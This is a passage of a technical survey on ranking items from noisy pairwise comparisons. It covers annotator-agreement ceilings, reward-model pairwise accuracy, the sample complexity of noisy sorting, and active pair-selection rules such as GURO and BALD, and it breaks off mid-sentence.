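A ranking can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so the agreement rate between two annotators is too low a ceiling, though researchers often use it as one. Two annotators who each pick the better item 75 per cent of the time agree on only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5$ per cent of pairs, because they agree only when both are right or both are wrong. A perfect ranking agrees with each of them 75 per cent of the time. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrated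 this with two simulated annotators who sorted items into two classes. A model trained on their noisy labels had an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.67 against those annotators, while they scored 0.58 against each other. A model can only do this if it can represent the rule behind the annotators' choices reasonably well.

Agreement does put limits on the ceiling. If annotators answer independently, with the same $p$ for each pair, and agree on a share $a$ of pairs, then

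$$a \;\le\; \bar p \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling is at its upper limit when all pairs are equally hard, and at its lower limit when every pair is either certain or a coin toss. At 62.5 per cent agreement, these limits are 75 and 62.5 per cent.

A ceiling estimated from only a few votes per pair can easily be too high. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, panels of five designers ranked four designs for each prompt, and their votes split three to two on 47 per cent of pairs. The paper gives one ceiling as 74.1 per cent, the average share of the five votes that went to the majority. But five coin tosses would produce an average majority of 69 per cent, even though nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time. The vote counts imply that two designers agreed on about 58 per cent of pairs, so by the formula above the ceiling for predicting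 one designer's answer is between 58 and 70 per cent.

The ceiling is higher when each test label is a majority vote, because voting removes some of the noise. If the better item wins each vote with probability 0.75, it wins a majority of five votes about 90 per cent of the time. The best of nine existing models tested on *TASTE* matched the panel's majority on 54.3 per cent of pairs, which is below the lowest of these ceilings.

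Grouping test items by how much the annotators agreed shows the effect of noise. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for yes-or-no findings on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95 per cent of the time when all five had agreed, and 63 per cent of the time when they had split three to two. On the split cases, the experts and the AI models had nearly the same average scores, even for findings where the models did much worse on the clear cases. An average over all the cases can therefore hide a real difference in skill.

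### Judging a ranking against a fitted order

Another way to measure error without a true order is to fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the available comparisons and treat the resulting order as the truth. Bergström and colleagues used the ImageClarity dataset to show how this can mislead. The dataset contains 100 versions of one image, distorted to different degrees, and 27,730 human comparisons of how distorted they look.

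They drew 1,000 of the comparisons and let two methods learn from that pool, TrueSkill, which ignores features, and GURO, their own method for choosing pairs, which here computed scores from image features. They then measured how far the same rankings were from two targets, a Bradley-Terry order fitted to those 1,000 comparisons and one fitted to all 27,730. TrueSkill appeared to be better against the first target after about 350 comparisons, but GURO ended up closer to the second.

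The smaller target is based on 20 appearances per image, so it contains errors. If an image happened to win too often in those 1,000 comparisons, it ranks too high in both the target and TrueSkill's ranking, because TrueSkill learns from the same answers and can give each image whatever score best fits them. The evaluation then counts this shared mistake as correct. GURO's scores have to follow the image features, so its ranking reproduces less of this noise, but it is marked wrong wherever it differs from the target, even where it is right. A method that fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the whole pool would match the target exactly, even if the target was wrong.

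The larger target has about 555 appearances per image and is much less noisy, but it is still an estimate. ImageClarity also has an objective order, given by the amount of distortion applied. When Bergström and colleagues measured distance to that order in their main experiment, the results were close to those from held-out comparisons, and the feature-based methods did slightly better against TrueSkill. This makes it unlikely that the larger target simply biased the results towards their own method.

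On the other two human datasets, of political advertisements and photographs of faces, TrueSkill also overtook the feature-based methods late in the run when the target was a fitted order. Those orders were fitted to comparisons in which each advertisement appeared only about 20 times and each photograph about 36 times, so the same bias is a likely cause. But features that miss part of what annotators respond to would produce a similar result, and neither dataset has an objective order that could be used to tell the two explanations apart.

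Held-out answers avoid this bias because no method has learned from them. Their noise lowers the accuracy of every ranking, but it doesn't favour rankings that fitted the noise in the training data. Measuring accuracy precisely takes many held-out answers. With 1,000 independent answers and an accuracy of 75 per cent, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

### Pairwise accuracy of reward models

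The usual test score for a reward model is this same held-out measure, pairwise accuracy. It is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher number to the response that the annotator preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends it along with calibration and a check of how the model behaves in use.

Pairwise accuracy is an average over many small rankings, often of two responses each, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt therefore leaves the accuracy unchanged, even though it would rearrange a single ranking of all responses to all prompts.

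Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test set. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfect reward model would score 95 per cent on pairs whose scores differ by 3, and 62 per cent on pairs whose scores differ by 0.5. An accuracy of 70 per cent could thus be poor on one test set and higher than a perfect model would score on another. Sriraman and Block define their pairwise error over responses drawn from the language model the reward model will be used with, so that the test has the same mixture of close and clear pairs as the intended use. Even then, a higher accuracy need not make the reward model more useful.

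Low scores on disputed pairs are hard to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study of open-ended responses, reports that the rank correlation between one reward model's scores and human scores was 0.25 over all 500 test cases and 0.11 over the 325 on which annotators disagreed most. The reward model may be worse at judging those 325 cases, but noisier human scores would lower the correlation even if it judged all 500 equally well.

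## How many comparisons does a full ranking take?

If every answer were correct, about 1,300 comparisons would be enough to rank 200 X-rays. With noisy answers, finding the exact order can take millions, because neighbouring items are nearly tied. An approximate order takes far fewer, although there is less theory on how many. This section covers items with no known features, so comparisons are the only evidence about them.

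There are 200! possible orders of 200 items. No comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders that are still possible, so any method may need $\log_2 200!$ comparisons, which rounds up to 1,246. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then merges them, never needs more than 1,345. Sorting $n$ items takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons.

Sorting needs so few comparisons because it uses earlier results to choose which pair to compare next. Without noise, two neighbours in the true order get the same result against every third item, so only a direct comparison can separate them. If the 19,900 pairs are compared in random order, it takes about 19,800 comparisons on average to reach the last of the 199 neighbouring pairs.

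### Near ties dominate the cost

Suppose the better of two items wins each comparison with probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. If judges compare them $Q$ times and the majority decides, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong decision to $e^{-2Q\Delta^2}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is therefore enough to have

$$Q \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\Delta^2}.$$

Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\Delta$ is about a quarter of the score gap when the gap is small, so the number of comparisons needed to order a close pair grows as one over the square of its score gap. The table shows this for 200 X-rays with scores spaced 0.05 apart and $\delta = 0.05$.

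| Places apart | Score gap | Chance the better item wins | Comparisons that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 51.2% | 9,600 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 56.2% | 390 |
| 20 | 1 | 73.1% | 29 |
| 60 | 3 | 95.3% | 8 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate of 9,600 comparisons for each neighbouring pair, while a normal approximation gives about 4,300. At the table's figure of 9,600, settling all 199 neighbouring pairs directly would take 1.9 million comparisons, and up to 5 per cent of the pairs might still be in the wrong order. These pairs are only 1 per cent of the total, so ordering them by coin toss would add only half a percentage point to the ordering error.

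### Counting wins until the order is certain

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses a method that only counts wins. In each round, the method compares every unplaced item with an opponent picked at random from all the other items. An item's share of wins estimates its average win probability, $\tau_i$, the chance that it beats a random opponent. When that share is far enough from the other items' shares, the method fixes the item's place and stops scheduling comparisons for it.

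Let $g_i$ be the distance between $\tau_i$ and the nearest other item's $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method finds the exact order after a number of comparisons that is at most of order

$$\log\frac{n}{\delta}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{g_i^2},$$

apart from a further factor that grows extremely slowly as the gaps shrink. The proof requires independent answers and distinct values of $\tau_i$, but it does not assume the Bradley-Terry model or any other formula for the win probabilities.

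Heckel and colleagues proved that a method that knows the Bradley-Terry formula still needs at least $c\,\log(1/2\delta)\sum_i 1/g_i^2$ comparisons on average, so knowing the formula can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. They also showed that some Bradley-Terry model can produce any achievable set of average win probabilities, so considering only Bradley-Terry models does not exclude the hard cases.

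However, the constant $c$ depends on how one-sided the pairs can be. It is 0.164 if every win probability lies between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if they lie between 1/4 and 3/4. For probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, the same formula gives 0.0009. The result is therefore not very informative for sets with many obvious pairs. In the extreme case where the better item always wins, a sorting method finds the best item in about $n\log n$ comparisons, while counting wins takes on the order of $n^2\log n$.

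Adaptive selection helps most when the gaps are unequal, because it can stop comparing items whose positions are already settled. If the average win probabilities are evenly spaced, finding the top $k$ items takes on the order of $n^2$ comparisons with adaptive selection and $n^3$ with random pairs, ignoring logarithms. Finding the full order takes about $n^3$ with either approach, because every item is equally close to its nearest neighbour.

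### Inserting items one at a time

Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, instead measure gaps by direct comparison. They assume a true order in which the better item of every pair wins more than half the time. The gap $\Delta_i$ is the smallest distance between one half and any of item $i$'s win probabilities against the other items.

Their algorithm inserts each item into an already sorted list by a noisy version of binary search. The search needs to know the gap in order to decide how often to repeat each comparison, so the algorithm starts with a large guess, which makes the first attempt cheap. If the guess is too large, the attempt will probably either succeed anyway or end as "unsure", and an unsure attempt leads to another with a smaller guess. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the final order is exact, and the number of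 comparisons is at most of order

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\left(\log\log\frac{1}{\Delta_i}+\log\frac{n}{\delta}\right).$$

Ren and colleagues proved a lower bound that essentially matches this if items win at least as often against opponents further below them in the ranking as against nearer ones, and if either $\delta$ is small or the gaps are not too unequal. The same lower bound holds when the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the algorithm is designed to use that fact. Under that model, asking annotators to pick the best of three or more items does not improve the worst case either.

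The choice of gap matters when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold. Suppose the better of any two items wins exactly 60 per cent of the time, however far apart they are. Every direct gap is then 0.1, but with 200 items the average win probabilities of neighbours differ by only 0.001. One divided by the square of the gap is 100 for the direct gap and about 990,000 for the gap in average win probability, so counting wins is a very poor method here. Under a Bradley-Terry model without very one-sided pairs, the two kinds of gap differ by at most a constant factor.

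### The error left by random comparisons

These guarantees are of little use to someone with 2,000 comparisons for 200 X-rays. Chen and colleagues studied a problem closer to this one, in which the number of comparisons is fixed and some error is allowed. In their model, each pair enters the sample with probability $p$, and judges compare every sampled pair $L$ times. The scores are roughly evenly spaced, with neighbours at least $\beta$ apart. If $\beta$ is at least about $1/n$, the smallest number of misordered pairs per item that any method can guarantee is of order

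$$\begin{cases} e^{-\Theta(Lp\beta)} & \text{if } Lp\beta > 1,\\[2pt] \min\!\big(n,\ 1/\sqrt{Lp\beta}\big) & \text{if } Lp\beta \le 1,\end{cases}$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Multiplying by $2/(n-1)$ converts this into the ordering error.

$Lp$ is the average number of comparisons per pair. For the X-rays with scores 0.05 apart, the exponential decline begins at about $Lp = 20$, or nearly 400,000 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, $Lp$ is only 0.1, so the second line applies, and halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. A rough normal approximation based on the Fisher information gives an ordering error of about 8 per cent for 2,000 random comparisons and about 4 per cent for 8,000. The theorem assumes much denser sampling than this, so its rate is only a guide here.

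Full ranking differs from related problems in having two regimes. According to Chen and colleagues, the best achievable error always falls exponentially for finding the top $k$ items, but never does for estimating scores. Finding the top $k$ requires separating items at only one boundary, whereas a full ranking requires separating every pair of neighbours. When there is too little data to tell neighbours apart, placing an item is much like estimating its score.

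Random selection also uses many comparisons on pairs that reveal almost nothing. Chen and colleagues give an example of four players with scores of 201, 200, 199 and 0. The first two always beat the last player, so those matches cannot show which of the two is better, but matches against the third player can. Wider spacing therefore makes neighbours easier to tell apart but leaves each item with fewer close opponents to provide information.

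Chen and colleagues' algorithm divides the items into leagues of similar strength, then fits the Bradley-Terry model within and between neighbouring leagues. In simulations with 1,000 items, ordinary maximum likelihood had almost the same error as this algorithm. This suggests that maximum likelihood is already close to the best fit for a given set of answers, and that larger reductions in the number of comparisons must come from choosing better pairs.

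### Sorting as a way to choose pairs

A sorting algorithm finds close pairs without estimating any scores. Quicksort picks a random item as the pivot, compares every other item with it, and divides them into a better and a worse group. It then repeats this within each group, so later comparisons are between increasingly similar items.

*Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) analyses Quicksort when some answers are wrong. Quicksort never compares the same pair twice, and it still finishes after about $n\log n$ comparisons. The paper measures error by total displacement, which is Spearman's footrule summed over the items instead of averaged. Each wrong answer adds at most twice the distance between the two items' true places. Under the Bradley-Terry model, most wrong answers involve close items, so they add little displacement. If the average spacing between scores stays fixed, the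 total displacement after one run grows only in proportion to $n$. No method that compares each pair at most once can improve on that rate.

Maystre and Grossglauser also proved that combining about $(\log n)^5$ runs puts all but a vanishing share of items in exactly the right place. This takes on the order of $n(\log n)^6$ comparisons, while random pairs require on the order of $n^2$. If we ignore constants, $n(\log n)^6$ is smaller than $n^2$ only above about 24 million items, so experiments are a better guide for ordinary budgets.

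One practical method sorts the items repeatedly until the comparison budget runs out, even if the last sort is incomplete. It then discards the resulting orders and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparison results. This keeps information that a single sort ignores, such as conflicting results for the same pair in different sorts.

They tested it on 100 kinds of sushi, drawing answers from 225,000 comparisons derived from people's rankings. After one complete sort, which took slightly under 1,000 comparisons, the method did as well as Bayesian methods that choose the pair with the greatest expected information. Sorting selected 10,000 pairs in a fraction of a second, while the Bayesian methods took several hours. Another method always chose the pair with the closest estimated scores. It became steadily worse relative to the others as the number of comparisons grew, because it kept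 returning to a few pairs that were hard to tell apart.

With 6,120 animated images and a million simulated answers, random selection left a total displacement 23 per cent larger than merge sort did and 14 per cent larger than Quicksort did. Merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random selection to reach any given displacement. Sorting's gains over random selection were also large in a simulation with 200 items, but the items' scores covered a range of 40. The winner of almost every random pair was therefore predictable, which made random selection unusually wasteful.

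### Ranking language models by sorting

Sorting can also rank language models, but then each comparison involves a choice of prompt as well as a pair of models. In November 2026, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, presented a method from Google that chooses both. A sorting algorithm requests a pair of models, and a statistical test collects judgements until it can name the better one. In its simplest form, the test works as follows:

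1. Give each of the two models a running total of 1.
2. Draw a prompt, obtain a response from each model, and ask a person which response is better.
3. Multiply the winner's total by $2\nu$ and the loser's by $2(1-\nu)$, where $\nu$ is at least one half and below 1.
4. Stop when either total reaches $1/\alpha$, and declare that model the better one. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of naming the wrong model. If $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 20. With $\nu = 0.7$, each judgement multiplies the winner's total by 1.4 and the loser's by 0.6, so nine wins in a row end the test. If one model wins 70 per cent of the time, the test takes about 36 judgements on average. At 55 per cent, with $\nu = 0.55$, it takes about 600. The better model's lead over one half is a quarter as large in the second case, and the test takes about 16 times as many judgements, consistent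 with the inverse-square rule.

Each total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on that model before every judgement. If the model is not better, the bets are fair at best, so the expected total never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the total has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This makes the test anytime-valid, meaning that one can check the result after every judgement without raising the error rate above $\alpha$. An ordinary 5 per cent significance test loses its guarantee if someone repeats it after each judgement and stops at the first significant result.

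The full version sets $\nu$ from the win rate observed so far and favours prompts on which people are likely to clearly prefer the model that seems to be ahead. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, predicts those preferences from the text of the prompts and earlier judgements. To correct for this selection, the test multiplies both totals by the prompt's intended probability divided by the probability with which the method drew it. Bad predictions can slow the test, but the error guarantee still holds.

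Prompt selection helped only modestly. Across the three datasets, it needed fewer judgements than uniform sampling in 57 to 59 per cent of trials.

The method also varies $\alpha$ between pairs. It allows a higher chance of error when a pair would take many comparisons to settle, or when the models are so close that a mistake would matter little. If the values of $\alpha$ for all pairs the sort might need add up to at most $\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the final order matches the one that error-free tests would have produced.

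Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used existing labels from LMArena (140,000 human judgements), Preference Proxy Evaluations (16,000) and UltraFeedback (63,000 comparisons). From each dataset, they selected a group of models in which every pair had labels. The table shows each ranking's percentage agreement with the labels, with the percentage of available labels used in brackets.

| Method | LMArena, 46 models | Preference Proxy Evaluations, 19 models | UltraFeedback, 17 models |
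|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins (Heckel and colleagues) | 59.8 (72.9) | 57.4 (51.8) | 65.4 (64.8) |
| Quicksort, constant $\alpha$ | 61.9 (15.0) | 58.4 (29.7) | 74.9 (11.5) |
| Quicksort, varying $\alpha$ | 61.0 (9.7) | 59.3 (21.8) | 74.7 (6.8) |
| Merge sort, varying $\alpha$ | 60.1 (9.7) | 58.3 (21.7) | 74.5 (7.6) |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 62.6 (100) | 59.8 (100) | 75.0 (100) |
| Upper limit for any order | 63.7 | 60.8 | 75.2 |

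Random orders agree with about 50 per cent of labels. Other baselines combined sorting with an earlier method for choosing test prompts, and used 17 to 31 per cent of the labels to reach similar agreement. HodgeRank, which like Bradley-Terry fits a score to each model but allows for circular preferences, matched Bradley-Terry almost exactly when given all the labels.

The new method came close to the full-data fit with about 7 to 22 per cent of the labels. But agreement with labels differs from ordering error, and a small difference in agreement can correspond to many reversed pairs. On LMArena, Quicksort with varying $\alpha$ had 1.6 points lower agreement than Bradley-Terry. Reversing 16 per cent of all pairs would produce the same gap if the better model in each of those pairs won 55 per cent of the time.

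The experiments also lack the most important baseline for a fixed budget, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to an equally small random sample of the labels. Without it, one cannot tell how much of the reduction in labels comes from sorting and how much from the datasets having more labels than a good ranking needs. The sort also keeps only the winner of each test, so refitting a model to all the judgements, as Maystre and Grossglauser do, might improve the order without requiring more labels.

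### What remains unknown about fixed budgets

The Google method determines when to stop as it runs, so the 7 to 22 per cent is a test result, not a preset budget. If it has to stop earlier, its guarantee for the whole order no longer applies. A method's final performance can also be very misleading about its performance on a smaller budget, because stopping a sort halfway can leave a very poor ranking. In the document-ranking experiments of Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues, the sorting algorithm heapsort was slightly ahead after 500 calls, but after 200 it scored only 6 per cent on NDCG@10, compared with about 49 per cent for the initial list.

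The lower bounds for exact ranking apply only to methods that keep the chance of error below $\delta$ however close the items are, so they do not fill this gap. No method that always stops at 2,000 comparisons can do that, because the items could be too close to order that reliably from 2,000 answers.

Even finding the single best option with a fixed budget of observations is theoretically difficult. If the true distributions were known, one could calculate how to divide the budget among the options so that the chance of picking the wrong one falls exponentially at the fastest rate. Many procedures estimate this ideal division as they go. *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (Li and Wan, 2026) proves that when each observation is a yes or a no, the chance of error does not fall exponentially for any procedure that converges to both the best option and the ideal division. Reserving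 a share of the budget for equal sampling restores the exponential decline, and with three or more options this mixture can do better than equal sampling alone. The paper also cites a 2023 proof by Degenne that no single procedure achieves the ideal rate on every problem, even with two yes-or-no options.

None of these papers gives a lower bound on the ordering error left in a full ranking after a fixed number of actively chosen comparisons. Chen and colleagues' bound covers pairs chosen at random, and Maystre and Grossglauser's covers methods that never repeat a pair. Counting possible answers doesn't give a bound either, because 2,000 yes-or-no answers can be combined in more ways than 200 items can be ordered.

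A rough calculation indicates how much active selection could help. A comparison is most informative when the two scores are equal. If all 2,000 comparisons of the evenly spaced X-rays were that informative, the normal approximation would give an ordering error of about 5 per cent, against 8 per cent for random pairs. Random pairs would need about two and a half times as many comparisons to reach 5 per cent.

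## Which pairs should be compared when items have known features?

When a model computes scores from features, each answer changes the estimated weights and therefore the scores of all the items. A comparison can be useful even when the order of its two items is already clear, if it helps estimate a weight that many other pairs depend on.

Known features can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed if every answer is correct. *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) treats $n$ items as points in a $d$-dimensional space and ranks them by their distance from a reference point. This leaves only about $n^{2d}$ possible orders. A learner that uses earlier answers to choose each pair needs slightly more than $d \log n$ comparisons on average, while one that picks pairs at random needs to compare almost all pairs.

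Random pairs do much better when an approximate order is enough. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, allowed noisy answers and assumed normally distributed features. They proved that, for a large enough number of items $n$ with $d$ features each, on the order of $dn(\log n)^3/\epsilon^2$ random comparisons suffice to estimate the weights to within $\epsilon$, up to a common scale. This number grows only a little faster than the number of items.

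### From a wrong probability to a wrong order

Bergström and colleagues derived a bound on the ordering error that depends on which pairs the learner has compared, and then used it to choose pairs. For items $i$ and $j$, let $z_{ij} = x_i - x_j$ be the difference between their features. Two quantities come from the fitted model:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\hat\theta^{\top} z_{ij}), \qquad v_{ij} = \sqrt{z_{ij}^{\top} H^{-1} z_{ij}}.$$

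Let $p_{ij}$ be the predicted chance that $i$ beats $j$, $v_{ij}$ the standard error of the predicted score gap, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the distance between the true chance and one half. The fit reverses the pair only if the predicted chance is on the wrong side of one half, which requires an error larger than $\Delta_{ij}$.

Suppose the predicted score gap is wrong by $e$. The predicted chance is then wrong by at most

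$$p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,|e| + \tfrac14 e^2.$$

If this sum exceeds $\Delta_{ij}$, at least one of its parts exceeds $\Delta_{ij}/2$. That requires $|e|$ to be larger than either $\Delta_{ij}/\big(2p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\big)$ or $\sqrt{2\Delta_{ij}}$.

The error $e$ comes from the noise in the answers. At the maximum-likelihood fit the gradient is zero, which makes $e$ a weighted sum of the differences between each answer and its true probability. Such a sum is roughly normal with standard deviation $v_{ij}$, and a normal variable exceeds $a$ in size with probability at most $e^{-a^2/2v_{ij}^2}$. Putting in the two thresholds for $a$ gives two exponential terms. The proof adds a factor $dC$ to both, because the true weights are unknown and the errors are not exactly normal:

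$$\alpha_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\Delta_{ij}^2}{8dC\,\big[p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,v_{ij}\big]^2}\right), \qquad \beta_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\Delta_{ij}}{dC\,v_{ij}^2}\right).$$

After $T$ comparisons, the fit reverses the pair with probability at most $2dT(\alpha_{ij} + \beta_{ij})$, if neither $\alpha_{ij}$ nor $\beta_{ij}$ exceeds $1/(4dT)$. The constant $C$ is at least 3 and depends on the sizes of the weights and features and on how well the comparisons cover every direction in feature space.

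The ordering error is the share of reversed pairs, so its expected value is at most

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \min\big\{1,\; 2dT(\alpha_{ij} + \beta_{ij})\big\}.$$

To get a simpler result, Bergström and colleagues number the items by true rank and take a $\Delta_*$ small enough that $\Delta_{ij} \ge |i-j|\,\Delta_*$ for every pair. They also replace each pair's uncertainty with the largest in the whole set. The sum then becomes a geometric series, and Markov's inequality gives

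$$P(E \ge \epsilon) \le \frac{4dT}{\epsilon n}\left(\frac{\alpha_*}{1-\alpha_*} + \frac{\beta_*}{1-\beta_*}\right),$$

where $\alpha_*$ and $\beta_*$ are the largest values of the two terms when $\Delta_*$ takes the place of $\Delta_{ij}$.

For 35 features and 2,000 comparisons, the condition on $\alpha_{ij}$ holds only if $\Delta_{ij}$ is more than 100 times as large as $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})v_{ij}$, whereas an ordinary significance test would require a ratio of only about 2. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee with this many comparisons, but it still shows which quantity a learner should try to reduce.

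*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) bounds the same ordering error by a similar sum, with a term for each pair that shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons and the square of the score gap. Its method sets each pair's share of the comparisons before collecting any answers, and its bound uses one noise constant for all pairs. Bergström and colleagues' bound uses a separate noise level for each pair, estimated from the answers.

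### The GURO rule

The product $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})v_{ij}$ in the leading term $\alpha_{ij}$ is approximately the standard error of the predicted chance. Its first factor measures how noisy the answers about this pair are, and is largest when each item wins half the time. Its second factor measures how uncertain the model is about the score gap. Greedy Uncertainty Reduction for Ordering, or GURO, works as follows:

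1. Fit the weights to all the answers so far.
2. Compute $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})v_{ij}$ for every pair.
3. Ask an annotator about the pair with the largest value, add the answer to the data, and return to step 1.

Comparing items $i$ and $j$ adds $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})z_{ij}z_{ij}^{\top}$ to the Fisher information. At the current weights, this divides the pair's variance $v_{ij}^2$ by $1 + p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})v_{ij}^2$ and never increases the variance of any other pair. But GURO is a heuristic, because comparing the most uncertain pair doesn't always lower the maximum uncertainty the most.

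The Bayesian version, BayesGURO, draws 50 sets of weights from the posterior distribution, computes every pair's predicted chance under each set, and selects the pair whose predicted chance varies most. Apart from the effect of the prior, that variance is approximately the square of GURO's product. BayesGURO also suits projects where many annotators work at once, because fresh random draws can give each of them a different pair. GURO would give them all the same pair until the model is refitted.

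Scoring every pair at each step is slow when there are many items. 6,072 photographs, for example, make about 18 million pairs. A learner can score a random sample instead. On their largest dataset, Bergström and colleagues' hybrid methods scored 5,000 of roughly 100,000 available comparisons at each step, with no noticeable loss. Their longest run took less than 35 hours on one processor core. In a live project, waiting for the annotator would usually take longer than choosing the pair.

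### Rules that reduce model uncertainty

Without the noise factor, the rule selects the pair with the largest $v_{ij}$. Bergström and colleagues call this NormMin. They adapted it from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), where the goal was a small suboptimality gap, which is the value the final policy loses on the worst prompt.

Das and colleagues illustrate the need for such a rule with a set of $N$ prompts, each with two responses. The responses differ in the same feature for every prompt except one. A learner that samples far fewer than $N$ prompts at random will probably miss the exception, and its learned weights can then give a higher score to the wrong response there. A learner that searches for the largest $v_{ij}$ finds the exception quickly. Finding it matters a great deal if success depends on the worst prompt, but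 misordering that pair adds only $1/N$ to the share of misordered pairs.

Statisticians use optimal design to choose informative measurements. G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence region around the weights. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, under which a D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction variance if both criteria use the same information matrix and the design can give any share of the budget to any comparison. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) applies this to ranking, arguing that a smaller maximum prediction error brings the learned order closer to the true one. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses D-optimal design to select comparisons for reward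 models.

A learner that greedily adds one comparison at a time can also use the D-optimal criterion. Comparing items $i$ and $j$ multiplies the determinant of $H$ by $1 + p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})v_{ij}^2$, so the learner should select the pair with the largest $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})v_{ij}^2$. This rule gives noisy pairs more weight than NormMin does, but less than GURO does.

Suppose that the pairs have no features in common, so an answer about one gives no information about the others. One pair is evenly matched, with $p(1-p) = 0.25$. Another has an obvious answer because its scores are 3 apart, which gives $p(1-p) = 0.045$. In the long run, NormMin compares the obvious pair 5.5 times as often as the even one, because each answer about the obvious pair barely reduces its $v_{ij}$ and so NormMin keeps selecting it. Greedy D-optimal selection compares the two pairs equally often, and GURO compares the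 even pair 5.5 times as often as the obvious one.

### Information gain

BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, selects the comparison whose answer should reveal most about the weights. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write the expected gain as

$$h\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma(\theta^{\top}z_{ij})]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(\sigma(\theta^{\top}z_{ij}))\big],$$

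where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The expectations are over the posterior distribution of the weights. The expression measures how unpredictable the answer is now, minus how unpredictable it would remain if the weights were known.

A learner that always selects the pair with the least predictable answer keeps comparing near ties, even when earlier answers have shown that they are near ties. The subtraction in BALD prevents this common failure by giving such pairs almost no value, because every plausible set of weights predicts roughly even odds. A pair with an unpredictable answer is worth comparing only if some plausible weights favour one item and some favour the other.

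Bergström and colleagues argue that this is a disadvantage for ranking, because the learner may need to compare a noisy pair several times to get its order right. However, when $v_{ij}$ is small, the information gain is nearly proportional to $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})v_{ij}^2$, the same quantity that greedy D-optimal selection maximises. For a given $v_{ij}$, BALD therefore still favours pairs with noisy answers, though less strongly than GURO.

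### Selecting pairs whose order is still in doubt

None of the rules so far directly checks whether a pair's order is already known. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 4 with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 6, and another has an estimated gap of 0.2 with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so that pair's order is fairly certain.

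Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore use the position of the interval as well as its width. If the interval extends $D_{ij}$ on either side of the estimated gap $\hat g_{ij}$, their greedy rule selects the pair with the largest

$$D_{ij} - |\hat g_{ij}|.$$

This is how far the interval extends past zero. It is negative if the interval lies wholly on one side of zero, and the learner then does not compare that pair while the order of any other pair is still uncertain.

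Zhao and Jun prove the advantage for a set of $d$ pairs that have no features in common. One pair has a true score gap of $\epsilon < 1/4$, and the others each have a gap of 1. Their goal is fixed confidence, meaning that every pair must be in the right order with high probability. Ignoring logarithms, their bound is on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels for selecting the widest interval and $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ for their own rule.

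The difference arises because the number of comparisons a pair needs is proportional to one over the square of its gap. Selection by width spreads comparisons almost evenly, so every pair gets roughly as many as the near tie needs. The Zhao-Jun rule stops comparing the easy pairs once their intervals exclude zero. With $d = 35$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two expressions are 3,500 and 135. GURO would do little better than selection by width here, because it compares the near tie only about 1.3 times as often as each of the other pairs.

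A fixed budget makes this advantage much smaller. If the learner divided 2,000 labels equally among the 35 pairs, each pair would get about 57, and the expected share of misordered pairs would be about 1 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the near tie, so settling that pair completely would lower the share by only about one percentage point. The example also fits separate prompts better than a single ranking, because pairs in a single ranking share items and therefore features.

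Zhao and Jun's other algorithm works in rounds, dropping pairs whose order it has settled. Its main measure of difficulty is

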